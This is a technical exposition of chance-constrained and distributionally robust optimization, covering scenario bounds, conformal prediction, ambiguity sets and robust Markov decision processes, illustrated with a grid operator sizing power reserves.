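Problems with many variables are often far from fully supported. Suppose 400 regions each set a reserve from the same 1,000 recorded hours, and the operator wants to limit the probability that any region falls short. With d = 400 and β = 10⁻⁶, the scenario theorem guarantees only that the violation probability is below about 47%. But if one weather system drives most of the shortfalls, the same few hours will produce the largest recorded shortfall in almost every region, and they will be the only support constraints.

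After solving, the operator can count the support constraints. The "wait-and-judge" results use this observed number, s, in place of d. Garatti and Campi's 2019 paper gives lower and upper limits on the violation probability for each value of s. If 20 hours support the 400 reserves, their formula puts the violation probability between about 0.4% and 5.6%, again with β at 10⁻⁶. Removing all of the other 980 hours would not change the decision, so they are evidence in its favour, much as a test set would be.

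Garatti and Campi tested the theory on a problem with this structure. The task was to find 400 numbers, each at least as large as the matching coordinate of all 1,000 random points. They solved it 100,000 times for each of two distributions. The violation probabilities followed quite different patterns under the two distributions, but in both cases the pairs of s and V concentrated in the narrow band that the theory predicts.

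When d is low, the wait-and-judge formula gives a slightly looser limit than the original theorem. The reserve problem is known in advance to have one support constraint, so the original theorem gives a limit of 1%. The wait-and-judge formula gives about 1.5% for the same 1,375 hours, because it must hold for every value of s that could have occurred.

As data accumulate, the two limits close in on s/N. *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) showed that the gap shrinks at a rate of about ln(N)/√N. For the upper limit, *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) improved this to 1/√N, the rate at which one can estimate the failure probability of a fixed decision by counting its failures. Choosing the decision with the same data therefore doesn't slow the estimate down. The 2026 result also covers several machine-learning methods,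 including support vector machines, which classify new cases using a few decisive training examples. For a support vector machine, the count is the number of decisive examples plus any others that it misclassifies, so eight decisive examples and three further errors give a count of 11.

The number of support constraints, s, can be misleading if scenarios coincide. Suppose the operator records shortfalls to the nearest 10 MW and the largest value occurs twice. Removing either copy leaves the reserve unchanged, so neither is a support constraint and s is zero, although the reserve depends on that value. Optimization theorists call this degeneracy. Many wait-and-judge results assume it doesn't occur, but the 2008 theorem doesn't need that assumption. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which describes a software toolbox for scenario problems, uses repeated constraints as its simple example of degeneracy.

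### Decisions that are not convex

Many practical decisions are not convex, such as whether to turn a power station on or off. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), on planning when to run power stations, points out that the proof of the scenario theorem uses convexity only to cap the number of support constraints at d. If a planner can find another cap for a non-convex problem, the theorem holds with that cap in place of d, provided the problem is not degenerate.

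In a non-convex problem, the number of support constraints may have no upper limit. Suppose a maintenance job must start as early as possible, and each scenario rules out a short period. If ten of these periods overlap end to end, and each covers some time that the others don't, the job can't start until all ten have passed. Removing any one of them would allow an earlier start, so all ten are support constraints, even though the problem has only one decision variable. A longer chain would produce more. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a formal counterexample of this kind, in which the number of support constraints is unbounded, so the standard theorem does not apply.

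Wait-and-judge methods don't need a cap on the number of scenarios that determine the decision, because they use the number observed in the sample. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) developed a wait-and-judge theory for general decision rules, including ones that don't optimize anything. For 1,000 scenarios of which 20 determine the decision, it bounds the violation probability at 11.2% with β = 10⁻⁶, about twice the bound later proved for convex problems. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti, 2025) shows that the main wait-and-judge results hold without convexity.

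Counting takes more care, though, when the problem is non-convex. Suppose the operator can buy reserve only in blocks of 100 MW. The largest recorded shortfall is 240 MW and the next is 190 MW, so the operator buys 300 MW. The 240 MW hour leaves 60 MW to spare, but without it 200 MW would have been enough, so it is a support constraint. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that this can happen in non-convex problems, whereas in convex ones it is often enough to check the constraints that the solution meets with nothing to spare. If the second-largest shortfall had been 230 MW, the operator would still buy 300 MW after removing either hour alone, so neither would be a support constraint. The paper therefore counts the smallest list of scenarios that reproduces the decision on its own, which here contains one hour.

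### The link to conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method developed in machine learning, gives a similar guarantee for an error margin around the output of any predictive model. The user scores the model's error on each of N cases not used in training and takes one of the highest scores as the margin. If the next case is interchangeable with the others, its score exceeds the largest of the N with probability at most 1/(N + 1), and the second largest with probability at most 2/(N + 1). These bounds follow from the same argument about ranks that gave 1/1,376 for the reserve.

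O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) showed in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that conformal prediction, with a suitable score, yields the known limit of d/(N + 1) on the average violation probability of a fully supported scenario problem. Conversely, choosing the margin is a one-variable scenario problem in which the planner discards the highest scores. When the planner discards r scenarios in batches, as in Romao and colleagues' scheme, the limit becomes (r + d)/(N + 1).

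The basic conformal guarantee averages over both the data and the next case, so it doesn't separate ε from β. Setting the reserve at the largest shortfall in 99 recorded hours gives an average violation probability of exactly 1%, so a conformal guarantee at that level needs only 99 records. But there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the hours sampled produce a reserve with a violation probability above 1%. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes 1,375 records. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the scenario theorem also gives conformal guarantees of this stricter kind, which hold for the particular data set in hand.

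Some of the average guarantees hold under exchangeability, which is weaker than independence and requires only that the order of the cases carry no information. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the link to the more general ways of discarding scenarios that control engineers use. It describes the benefit as mainly interpretive, since the bounds are no stronger than those of classical scenario theory.

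### What the samples have to be like

The theorem requires scenarios that are independent and that come from the distribution the system will face in use. It is hard to satisfy both requirements at once. A computer can draw independent scenarios from a model, but the guarantee then holds for the model and not necessarily for the real grid. Recorded hours come from the real grid, but if weather keeps shortfalls correlated over blocks of about ten hours, a year contains only about 876 independent observations, fewer than the 1,375 the operator needs. The next section addresses distribution shift with ambiguity sets.

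Guarding against rare events requires many scenarios, even when the samples are perfect. The 48 million scenarios for ten variables at ε = 10⁻⁶ would take about 5,400 years to collect at one per hour. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026) give a less extreme case in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*. With one variable, ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence, a standard rule requires 7,992 scenarios. The exact formula lowers this to 2,995. They also note that structural engineers require failure probabilities below 10⁻⁴ for critical infrastructure.

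Using the same samples more cleverly cannot remove this data requirement, for the same reason as in the million-mile car example. If a failure has an hourly probability just above ε, the probability of seeing no failures in N independent hours is about (1 − ε)^N. Keeping that probability below β takes about ln(1/β)/ε hours. If ε and β are both one in a million, that is 13.8 million hours, or nearly 1,600 years. Certifying such a risk level with less data requires some prior knowledge of the distribution.

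### What extra knowledge buys

If the distribution is known, *importance sampling* can draw scenarios from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weight each one by how much less likely it is under the true distribution. Under the operator's bell curve, a reserve of 372 MW falls short in one hour in 10,000. Ordinary simulation needs about a million draws to estimate this probability to within about a tenth of its value. If the operator moves the centre of the bell curve to 372 MW, about half the draws are failures, and about 420 draws give the same accuracy.

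Estimating the risk of one reserve is easier than choosing among many decisions, because the dangerous region changes with the decision. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) looks for a set of outcomes that contains every failure of every decision worth considering, and whose probability is of the same order as ε. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ and such a set has probability 10⁻⁵. If the planner samples only from this set, the decision may fail on a tenth of it, so the usual rule for ten variables requires about 480 scenarios instead of 48 million. This number does not grow as ε shrinks, as long as the set's probability shrinks in proportion.

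This requires a proof that the set contains all the relevant failures, a reliable value for its probability and a way to sample from it. The paper obtains all three for some problems by using the structure of those problems. There is no general method, and *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (2020) warns that importance sampling and related methods still need on the order of 1/ε samples in the worst case.

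Choi and colleagues assume less. They need to know how fast the distribution's tails fall off and how the constraint behaves at extreme values, but not the distribution itself. In the reserve problem, for example, a risk level of one in a million requires 475 MW if the shortfall follows the bell curve. The shortfall exceeds half of that, 238 MW, in about 0.9% of hours, and the operator can certify that level with roughly 1,580 records. Doubling the certified level then gives a reserve for the one-in-a-million target, without the 13.8 million records that direct certification would take.

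In the general method, the planner picks a scaling factor s, here 2, and solves an ordinary scenario problem with the decision scaled down by s. The required number of scenarios grows as ε^(−1/s^α) instead of 1/ε, where α describes the tail. For a bell curve α is 2, so with s = 2 the number grows as ε^(−1/4). The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds for all sufficiently small ε, but a planner may not know whether a particular ε is small enough.

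The result also depends heavily on α. If the shortfall had an exponential tail (α = 1), doubling a level exceeded in 0.9% of hours would only square that probability, so the operator would run short about once in 13,000 hours instead of once in a million. Choi and colleagues think α can be estimated reliably from data. But 1,580 hours contain almost no shortfalls near 475 MW, so the operator has to assume that the pattern among moderately bad hours continues at that level.

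## Ambiguity sets: guarantees that hold over many distributions

An operator who assumes that large shortfalls tail off like a bell curve has staked the guarantee on one guess. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces that guess with an ambiguity set 𝒫, and the chance constraint becomes:

the largest value of P(f(x, ξ) > 0) over all P in 𝒫 must be at most ε.

Checking a decision therefore means finding the distribution in 𝒫 under which it fails most often. Kuhn and colleagues call this search "nature's subproblem", imagining nature as an opponent that picks the distribution after seeing the decision. Because 𝒫 usually contains infinitely many distributions, much of the field's technical work goes into replacing the search with a formula or an optimization problem of ordinary size.

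When the ambiguity set 𝒫 has a single member, the constraint is the ordinary chance constraint. If 𝒫 instead contains every distribution on some range of outcomes, it includes one that puts all the probability on the worst outcome, so the decision has to work for every outcome in that range. Useful ambiguity sets lie between these two extremes.

### Known mean and variance

Suppose the operator knows only that the shortfall has mean 0 and standard deviation 100 MW. The ambiguity set contains every distribution with those two values. How often can the shortfall reach r megawatts under the worst of them?

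Write σ for the standard deviation and consider the function

q(ξ) = ((rξ + σ²) / (r² + σ²))².

It is never negative, it equals 1 at ξ = r, and it keeps rising beyond that point. So q is at least 1 whenever the shortfall is r or more, and its average can't be smaller than the probability of such a shortfall. But q is quadratic, so its average depends only on the mean and the variance, and it comes to σ²/(σ² + r²) for every distribution in the set. Setting this equal to ε gives

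r = σ · √((1 − ε)/ε).

The factor √((1 − ε)/ε) simply replaces the Gaussian multiplier Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). At a risk level of 1%, this raises the multiplier from 2.33 to 9.95 and the reserve from 233 to 995 MW.

| Risk level ε | Reserve under a bell curve | Reserve for any distribution with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 164 MW | 436 MW |
| 1% | 233 MW | 995 MW |
| 0.1% | 309 MW | 3,161 MW |
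| 0.01% | 372 MW | 10,000 MW |

A reserve smaller than 995 MW would not be enough. For example, a grid could have a shortfall of 995 MW in 1% of hours and a surplus of about 10 MW in all the others. The shortfall, counting surpluses as negative, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 MW, so this grid belongs to the set, and any reserve below 995 MW fails in 1% of hours. With a reserve slightly below 995 MW, a similar grid in the set would fail in slightly more than 1% of hours.

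The same multiplier works for many decisions at once. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the loss is a weighted sum of uncertain quantities, the robust constraint is the Gaussian formula with the new multiplier, so the mean of the sum plus 9.95 standard deviations must stay within the limit. The problem remains convex. They also report that the worst-case VaR and the worst-case CVaR over this set are equal. In the worst case all the bad hours are equally bad, so the CVaR condition no longer requires the extra 34 MW that the operator needed under a single bell curve.

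In practice the operator has to estimate the mean and variance too, and can allow for error by letting both vary within some distance of the estimates. For a single uncertain quantity, the Gelbrich distance between two mean-variance pairs is √((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²). By a formula given by Kuhn and colleagues, each megawatt of distance allowed adds 1/√ε megawatts to the reserve, which is 10 MW at ε = 1%. Allowing a distance of 10 MW would therefore raise the reserve from 995 to 1,095 MW.

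More data cannot bring the figure below 995 MW. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) points out that a longer record determines the moments more exactly but never shrinks the set to a single distribution. An operator with a century of hourly data would still be guarding against the two-valued grid above, even though the data would clearly rule it out. Assumptions about shape reduce the reserve somewhat. If the density has a single peak, a one-sided version of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers it to 659 MW.

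### Divergence balls

A more natural way to use a record is to start from a nominal distribution and include everything close to it. One large family of closeness measures, the φ-divergences, compares probabilities outcome by outcome. If the nominal distribution gives outcome i the probability pᵢ and another distribution gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

Σ pᵢ · φ(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Taking φ(s) = ½|s − 1| gives the *total variation distance*, and φ(s) = s ln s − s + 1 gives the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*.

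The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the true distribution is within η of the nominal one, the true violation probability is at most the nominal violation probability plus η. The opponent moves an amount η of probability from hours in which the reserve is sufficient to hours in which it isn't.

So the operator only has to solve an ordinary chance-constrained problem with ε − η in place of ε. For η = 0.5%, the nominal violation probability may be at most 0.5%, which requires a reserve of 258 MW under the bell curve. For η = 0.9%, it may be at most 0.1%, which requires 309 MW. At η = 1%, it must be zero. Even a reserve that never failed under the nominal distribution could fail in 1% of hours under the true one, so no violation probability below η can be certified unless the reserve covers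 every possible outcome.

Kullback–Leibler balls work in a similar way but have no such floor. Let p be the nominal violation probability. The opponent does best by making all the failing outcomes more probable by the same factor, so the worst violation probability v within a ball of radius ρ solves

v · ln(v/p) + (1 − v) · ln((1 − v)/(1 − p)) = ρ.

This equation depends on the decision only through p, so the robust constraint is again an ordinary chance constraint with a stricter risk level. Chen and colleagues credit this result to Hu and Hong. For ρ = 0.01 and ε = 1%, the stricter level is 0.16% and the reserve is 295 MW.

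The stricter nominal risk level can be zero or close to it. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) took 25 bell curves with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each of several distance measures, they found the nominal bell curve and the smallest radius that covered all 25, then calculated the nominal risk level needed to guarantee 1% throughout the set. With total variation, the radius was 0.24, which left no allowance for risk. The level was also zero, at least to four decimal places, for the Kullback–Leibler and Hellinger distances, and it was 0.03% for a χ² distance.

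The measure they recommend did much better, with a level of 0.49%. It bounds a ratio instead of a difference, so no event may be more than M times as probable as under the nominal distribution. The stricter risk level is then ε/M, which shrinks in proportion to ε and never reaches zero. With M = 2, the operator needs 258 MW at a risk level of 1% and 389 MW at 0.01%, only 17 MW more than the bell curve alone requires at 0.01%.

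A bell curve shifted upward by a single megawatt lies outside every such set around the original, however large M is, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the upper tail. The operator therefore has to choose a nominal distribution with heavier tails than any distribution the set is meant to cover. In Heinlein and colleagues' comparison, the best nominal bell curve for this measure had a standard deviation of 2.03, against 1.48 to 1.75 for the other measures. Part of the conservatism that robustness adds thus comes from the nominal distribution itself.

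Heinlein and colleagues show that a planner can also use a stricter risk level with the scenario approach, by drawing scenarios from the nominal distribution and running the usual calculation at ε/M instead of ε. With M = 2 and β at one in a million, the reserve problem needs 2,757 independent hours instead of 1,375, but the 1% limit then holds under any later distribution that at most doubles the probability of each event.

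Divergence balls have a serious weakness when the nominal distribution is the record itself. Most of them, including Kullback–Leibler balls, then contain only distributions on values that have already occurred. If the largest recorded shortfall is 290 MW, a reserve of 290 MW never fails under any distribution in the ball, whatever its radius, and the method would certify it even at a risk level of one in a billion. Chen and colleagues consider this a particular problem when data are few or the uncertain quantity has many dimensions, since the record then misses most possible values. Jiang and Guan address this by first smoothing the record into a continuous density.

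When there are only a few possible outcomes, the radius can come from classical statistics. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) sets it to φ″(1)/(2n) times a quantile of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the sample size and m the number of outcomes. If the operator sorts 8,760 independent hours into ten ranges of shortfall and wants 95% confidence that the ball contains the true distribution, the Kullback–Leibler radius is 0.00097, and the reserve may fall short in at most 0.62% of the recorded hours. The confidence level is approximate because the formula becomes exact only as n grows without limit.

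### Wasserstein balls

Total variation treats a shortfall of 300 MW and one of 301 MW as entirely different outcomes. The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart outcomes are. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the share of sand moved times the distance moved.

For the shortfall, this distance is measured in megawatts. Raising every hour's shortfall by 1 MW moves the distribution by 1 MW, and so does raising the shortfall by 100 MW in 1% of hours. A ball of radius θ contains every distribution within distance θ of the nominal one, including distributions that give probability to values nobody has recorded.

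Chen and colleagues describe the opponent's best strategy as greedy. It starts with the hours that are closest to failing, pushes each one just over the limit, and carries on until the budget runs out. A decision passes if pushing a fraction ε of the hours over the limit would cost at least θ. With N recorded hours, the condition is

(1/N) × (the sum of the εN smallest distances to failure) ≥ θ.

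For a reserve r, an hour with shortfall ξ is r − ξ megawatts from failure, or zero if the reserve already falls short.

A slightly more cautious version is easier to calculate. It limits the worst-case CVaR over the ball, and since the most damaging way to spend θ is on the worst fraction ε of the hours, each of those hours moves by θ/ε. The requirement becomes

r ≥ CVaR of the shortfall + θ/ε.

Under the bell curve, the CVaR at ε = 1% is 267 MW. A model error of θ = 1 MW adds θ/ε = 100 MW, so the operator has to buy about 367 MW (366 MW under the exact condition). If the decision multiplies several uncertain quantities, as in a portfolio, the added term is θ/ε times a measure of the decision's size. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) gives the linear case in full.

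The factor 1/ε guards against errors concentrated in a few hours. If every hour were 1 MW worse, 234 MW would be enough, but the ball also contains a grid on which the worst 1% of hours are each about 100 MW worse and the others are unchanged. At a risk level of 0.1%, the same average error of 1 MW adds 1,000 MW to the reserve, and at one in a million it adds a million megawatts. With a total variation ball, no finite reserve can be certified at risk levels below η. A Wasserstein ball always gives a finite reserve, though often one too large to be worth buying.

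If the distance uses the root-mean-square movement instead of the average, moving a few hours a long way uses far more of the budget. The CVaR version then adds θ/√ε, or 10 MW per megawatt of radius at ε = 1%.

The CVaR version can also be much more cautious than the exact condition. On the earlier grid, a failed power station causes an average shortfall of 2,000 MW in the worst 0.1% of hours. The CVaR is 433 MW, so a radius of 1 MW requires 533 MW. The exact condition counts those hours as already over the limit and depends only on how far the distribution must move to push another 0.9% of hours over it, which gives about 370 MW. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the CVaR approximation and splitting a joint constraint with Boole's inequality can both give far worse results than the exact solution.

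A CVaR condition can also be exact, but the problem is then harder to solve. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2018) applies the formula to the distance from failure, which cannot fall below zero, rather than to the loss, and obtains an exact condition of the form θ/ε plus a CVaR. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) derives another exact CVaR form. The exact problem needs binary variables because the distance from failure is generally not concave in the decision. For a single linear constraint, Chen and colleagues' formulation uses one binary variable per recorded scenario, the same number as sample average approximation. Robustness adds only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints.

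According to Chen and colleagues, Pflug and Wozabal first proposed Wasserstein ambiguity sets in 2007, but researchers long believed that the resulting problems were almost always intractable. Two papers from 2018 showed that many of these problems have convex reformulations.

### Choosing the radius

Every additional megawatt of the radius θ adds 100 MW to the operator's reserve, so the radius matters more than almost anything else in the model. The most direct approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data. The worst-case violation probability is then an upper bound on the true one, with the same confidence, for every possible decision at once. Unlike the scenario theorem's guarantee, this one doesn't depend on the number of decision variables.

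The necessary radius of the ambiguity set shrinks more slowly with additional data when there are many uncertain quantities. The standard result, by Fournier and Guillin, applies to distributions whose tails fall off fast enough. As Kuhn and colleagues present it, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/2) for one uncertain quantity, where N is the number of samples, but only like N^(−1/d) for d quantities when d is above 2. Halving the radius then takes 2ᵈ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much for ten regional shortfalls. A better proof would not help, because the rate is essentially the best possible. The constants also depend on how heavy the tails are, which the operator has to assume.

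The dependence on ε makes this worse. Cutting ε tenfold while keeping the reserve added for ambiguity the same requires a radius ten times smaller. That takes 100 times as many records in one dimension and ten billion times as many in ten dimensions. The scenario approach would need about ten times as many.

Even in one dimension, a ball that contains the true distribution requires a large margin. If the shortfall follows the bell curve, the average Wasserstein distance between a record of 100 independent hours and the true distribution is about 13 MW. At ε = 1%, a radius of that size adds 1,300 MW. With 8,760 independent hours, the average distance falls to about 1.4 MW, which still adds 140 MW. A radius that gives high confidence has to be larger than the average distance.

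The guarantee holds if the worst-case bound for the chosen decision is at least as high as that decision's true risk. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that a ball containing the true distribution is sufficient for this but not necessary. As the sample grows, the smallest radius that works often shrinks much faster than the radius needed to contain the true distribution.

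The reserve problem shows how large the difference can be, because we can calculate exactly how a rule performs on new data. Suppose the operator has a record of 100 independent hours and sets ε at 1%. One percent of the record is a single hour, so the Wasserstein condition reduces to buying reserve equal to the largest recorded shortfall plus 100θ. Now suppose many operators each draw their own record from the bell curve and apply this rule.

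| Radius θ | Average reserve | Share of operators whose true violation probability exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 251 MW | 37% |
| 0.25 MW | 276 MW | 15% |
| 0.5 MW | 301 MW | 3.2% |
| 1 MW | 351 MW | 0.006% |

A radius of 1 MW is less than a tenth of the typical distance to the true distribution, but it fails for only about one operator in 16,000.

That success depends on the bell curve, though. Suppose a grid has a shortfall of 800 MW in 1.5% of hours and a surplus of about 12 MW in the rest, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 99 MW. About 22% of 100-hour records contain no shortfall. An operator with such a record and a radius of 1 MW buys 88 MW of reserve and runs short in 1.5% of hours. A radius of 13 MW would have been enough. A guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the distribution therefore needs the large radius, because the small one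 relies on the record containing slightly smaller shortfalls whenever large ones are possible.

Theorists have worked out when a small radius is justified. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) credits Blanchet and co-authors with the first rule for choosing the radius that avoids the problem of dimension. They choose the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution for which the true best decision would be optimal, and its radius shrinks like N^(−1/2). *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) objects that this result holds only in the limit of large samples, while applications need guarantees for finite ones. Both papers give finite-sample guarantees that avoid the dimension problem under further conditions.

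Some of the gain comes from ignoring irrelevant dimensions. If the operator's constraint involves only the total shortfall over ten regions, only the one-dimensional distribution of that total matters. Kuhn and colleagues describe results that use this, in which the radius can shrink like N^(−1/2) for linear prediction models and shrinks like N^(−1/k) for models that depend on k combinations of the uncertain quantities.

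Most of these faster rates are for average losses, and many of the proofs require a loss that changes gradually, which rules out the step function whose average is the violation probability. The results can apply to the CVaR version instead, but its loss has a slope of 1/ε, so the bounds again get worse as the risk level ε shrinks.

Kuhn and colleagues also report that if the radius shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), the effect of robustness on the optimized average loss is eventually lost in the sampling noise, and the method behaves like plain sample averaging. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the caution built into the set outweighs the noise.

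Many users choose the radius by cross-validation. They set aside part of the record, solve the problem on the rest with several radii, and keep the radius whose decisions do best on the part set aside. They repeat this with other splits and average the results. This avoids having to know the constants, and it can find a small radius like the 1 MW that worked well under the bell curve.

Choosing the radius that performs best on test data also gives up the formal guarantee. The theorems apply to a radius fixed in advance or calculated by a specified rule, and picking the best performer exposes the choice to the optimizer's curse. Rare failures also make the comparison noisy. If a decision has a violation probability of 1%, a test portion of 100 independent hours has a 37% chance of containing no failures, so a sound radius and an unsafe one can give the same test result. The user can regain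 a guarantee by testing the final decision on fresh data, but that guarantee comes from the test, not the ambiguity set.

### Sampling error and distribution shift

A radius chosen from past records, whether by theorem or by cross-validation, allows only for *sampling error*, the difference between those records and the distribution that produced them. A distribution shift, such as the one the new solar farms cause, needs a separate allowance.

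Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from the record to the new distribution is at most the distance from the record to the old distribution plus the distance from the old distribution to the new one. More data from the old distribution shrink the first distance but not the second. If the operator has a year of independent hourly data and expects a shift of 8 MW, the radius has to be at least about 9.4 MW, and ten more years of the same data would reduce it only to about 8.4 MW.

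Suppose the solar farms widen the bell curve, raising its standard deviation from 100 to 110 MW. The operator doesn't know this but happens to choose an ambiguity set just large enough to contain the new distribution. The reserve at ε = 1% then depends heavily on the kind of set.

| Ambiguity set | Size needed to contain the new distribution | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| All bell curves with mean 0 and a limited standard deviation | 110 MW | 256 MW |
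| Kullback–Leibler ball around the old bell curve | 0.0097 | 294 MW |
| Wasserstein ball around the old bell curve | 8.0 MW | 1,064 MW |
| All distributions with mean 0 and a limited standard deviation | 110 MW | 1,094 MW |
| Total variation ball around the old bell curve | 4.6% | No finite reserve is enough |

All five sets cover the same shift, and the operator needs only 256 MW under the new distribution. The other sets require more reserve because they also contain other distributions. The Wasserstein ball, for instance, includes one in which shortfalls rise by 800 MW in 1% of hours. An operator who fears the sudden loss of a large power station may want that protection, but one who is sure that the solar farms will only widen the curve is paying for about 800 MW of unnecessary reserve.

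A larger shift can void any of these guarantees. If the standard deviation rose to 150 MW, the new distribution would lie outside every ball in the table, and the theorem would no longer apply. The reserve needed for a bell curve of that width is 349 MW, so a reserve of 1,064 MW would still be enough, but with 294 MW the operator would run short in about 2.5% of hours.

### The ambiguity set is itself an assumption

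A critic can object that DRO has only moved the problem, because a planner who doesn't know the distribution must instead assert that it belongs to a particular set, and nobody has verified that set's shape or size. The five reserves in the table, from 256 MW to infinity, come from five descriptions of the same shift. Someone who wants a particular answer could pick the set that gives it, and the words "worst case" would make the result sound more secure than it is.

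Data can support the claim that an ambiguity set contains the true distribution when the set is meant to cover sampling error, but only if the data are independent and the assumptions about the tails hold. If the set is meant to cover a future shift in the distribution, there are no data to support the claim. Credal sets, the sets of distributions used in some versions of guaranteed-safe AI, have the same problem.

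The defence is that every alternative makes a stronger assumption. Using the nominal distribution alone amounts to choosing an ambiguity set with a radius of zero, and a ball around the same distribution assumes less. The limit can also be met when the true distribution lies outside the ball. The operators who used a radius of 1 MW had balls that almost never contained the true distribution, but nearly all of these operators met the 1% limit.

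The operator can also avoid choosing a radius θ by starting with a proposed reserve and calculating how much error it can tolerate. A reserve of 500 MW keeps the violation probability at or below 1% for every distribution within about 2.3 MW of the old bell curve in Wasserstein distance. If the shortfall remains a bell curve with mean 0, the same reserve tolerates a standard deviation of up to 215 MW. Engineers can compare these margins with how far the distribution has moved from one year to the next, which gives evidence about the size of ordinary shifts but can't rule out an unprecedented one.

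Operating data can also provide evidence against a set. At a violation probability of 1%, a month of 720 independent hours should contain about seven shortages, so a month with 25 would be strong evidence that the true distribution lies outside the set. This check is possible only after the shortages have happened, and it is useless for very small risk levels. At one in a million, the operator would expect one shortage in 114 years. The operator then has to justify the set using knowledge of the grid, such as how much generating capacity a single fault could disconnect.

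## Guarantees for decisions made in sequence

Until now the grid operator has bought each hour's reserve separately, and one hour's purchase has not affected the next. If the reserve is a large battery, energy the operator uses at six o'clock is not available at seven, so one bad hour makes the next more dangerous.

Guarantees for single decisions give only a weak guarantee for a sequence of them. If a battery operator's risk of a shortage is at most 1% in every hour, Boole's inequality limits the risk over a day to 24%, and over 100 hours the limit reaches 100%, which is useless. A 1% limit calculated for a full battery also doesn't apply to an hour that starts with an empty one, and the operator's own choices affect how often the battery is empty. Records from one way of running the battery may contain very few of the situations that another way would create.

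A planner can extend a per-step limit on the chance of failure to a whole run if the limit holds after every possible history. If a machine's chance of failing at each step is between 0.1% and 0.3%, whatever has happened before, its chance of failing at least once in 100 steps is between 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ and 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or between 9.52% and 25.95%. The range of uncertainty grows from 0.2 percentage points for one step to about 16 for the run.

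### Robust value iteration

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a sequential problem by its states, the actions available in each state, and a reward for each step. After action a in state s, the system moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), which does not depend on how the system reached s. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and usually the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

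An ordinary MDP treats the transition probabilities as known. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set out a robust version, in which the planner knows only that the probabilities lie in some set. The planner looks for the policy that does best when an imagined opponent picks the most damaging probabilities from that set, which plays the same role as an ambiguity set.

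Suppose the battery is either full or low at the start of each hour, and a shortage ends the run. When the battery is low, the operator can import power or wait for a surplus. The operator knows each probability only as an interval:

| Battery and action | Shortage | Low next hour | Full next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.1–0.3% | 5–15% | 80–95% |
| Low, import | 0.5–1% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Low, wait | 0.2–2% | 70–90% | 5–25% |

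Let Vₙ(s) be the probability of getting through n more hours without a shortage that the operator can guarantee from state s. With no hours left, V₀ is 1 for both battery levels and 0 after a shortage. Robust value iteration then adds one hour at a time:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of { min over the allowed P(s, a, ·) of Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₙ(s′) }.

For one hour, the guarantee depends only on the shortage column. It is 0.997 with a full battery. With a low battery, it is 0.99 if the operator imports and 0.98 if the operator waits, so V₁(low) is 0.99.

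Over two hours, the opponent's choice must also account for the state the battery is in after the first hour. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives the procedure for intervals. The procedure ranks the next states from worst to best and gives each its lowest allowed probability. It then assigns the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its maximum before moving to the next. For a full battery, the lowest probabilities are 0.1% for shortage, 5% for low and 80% for full, which leaves 14.9%. Shortage gets another 0.2% and low another 10%, which brings both to their maximums, and full gets the last 4.7%. The guarantee is therefore 0.15 × 0.99 + 0.847 × 0.997, or about 0.993.

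After 24 rounds, an operator who starts with a full battery has a guaranteed 90.1% chance of getting through the day. The robust policy always imports when the battery is low, although waiting would be better if every probability took its most favourable value.

The extra computation can be small. In an earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui used Kullback–Leibler sets and found that the robust algorithm had the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

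### Rectangularity and its price

In the calculation, the opponent chose the worst probabilities for each row of the table separately. This property, called *rectangularity*, means that the opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for another. Iyengar proved that the main results of dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time, also hold for robust problems with this property.

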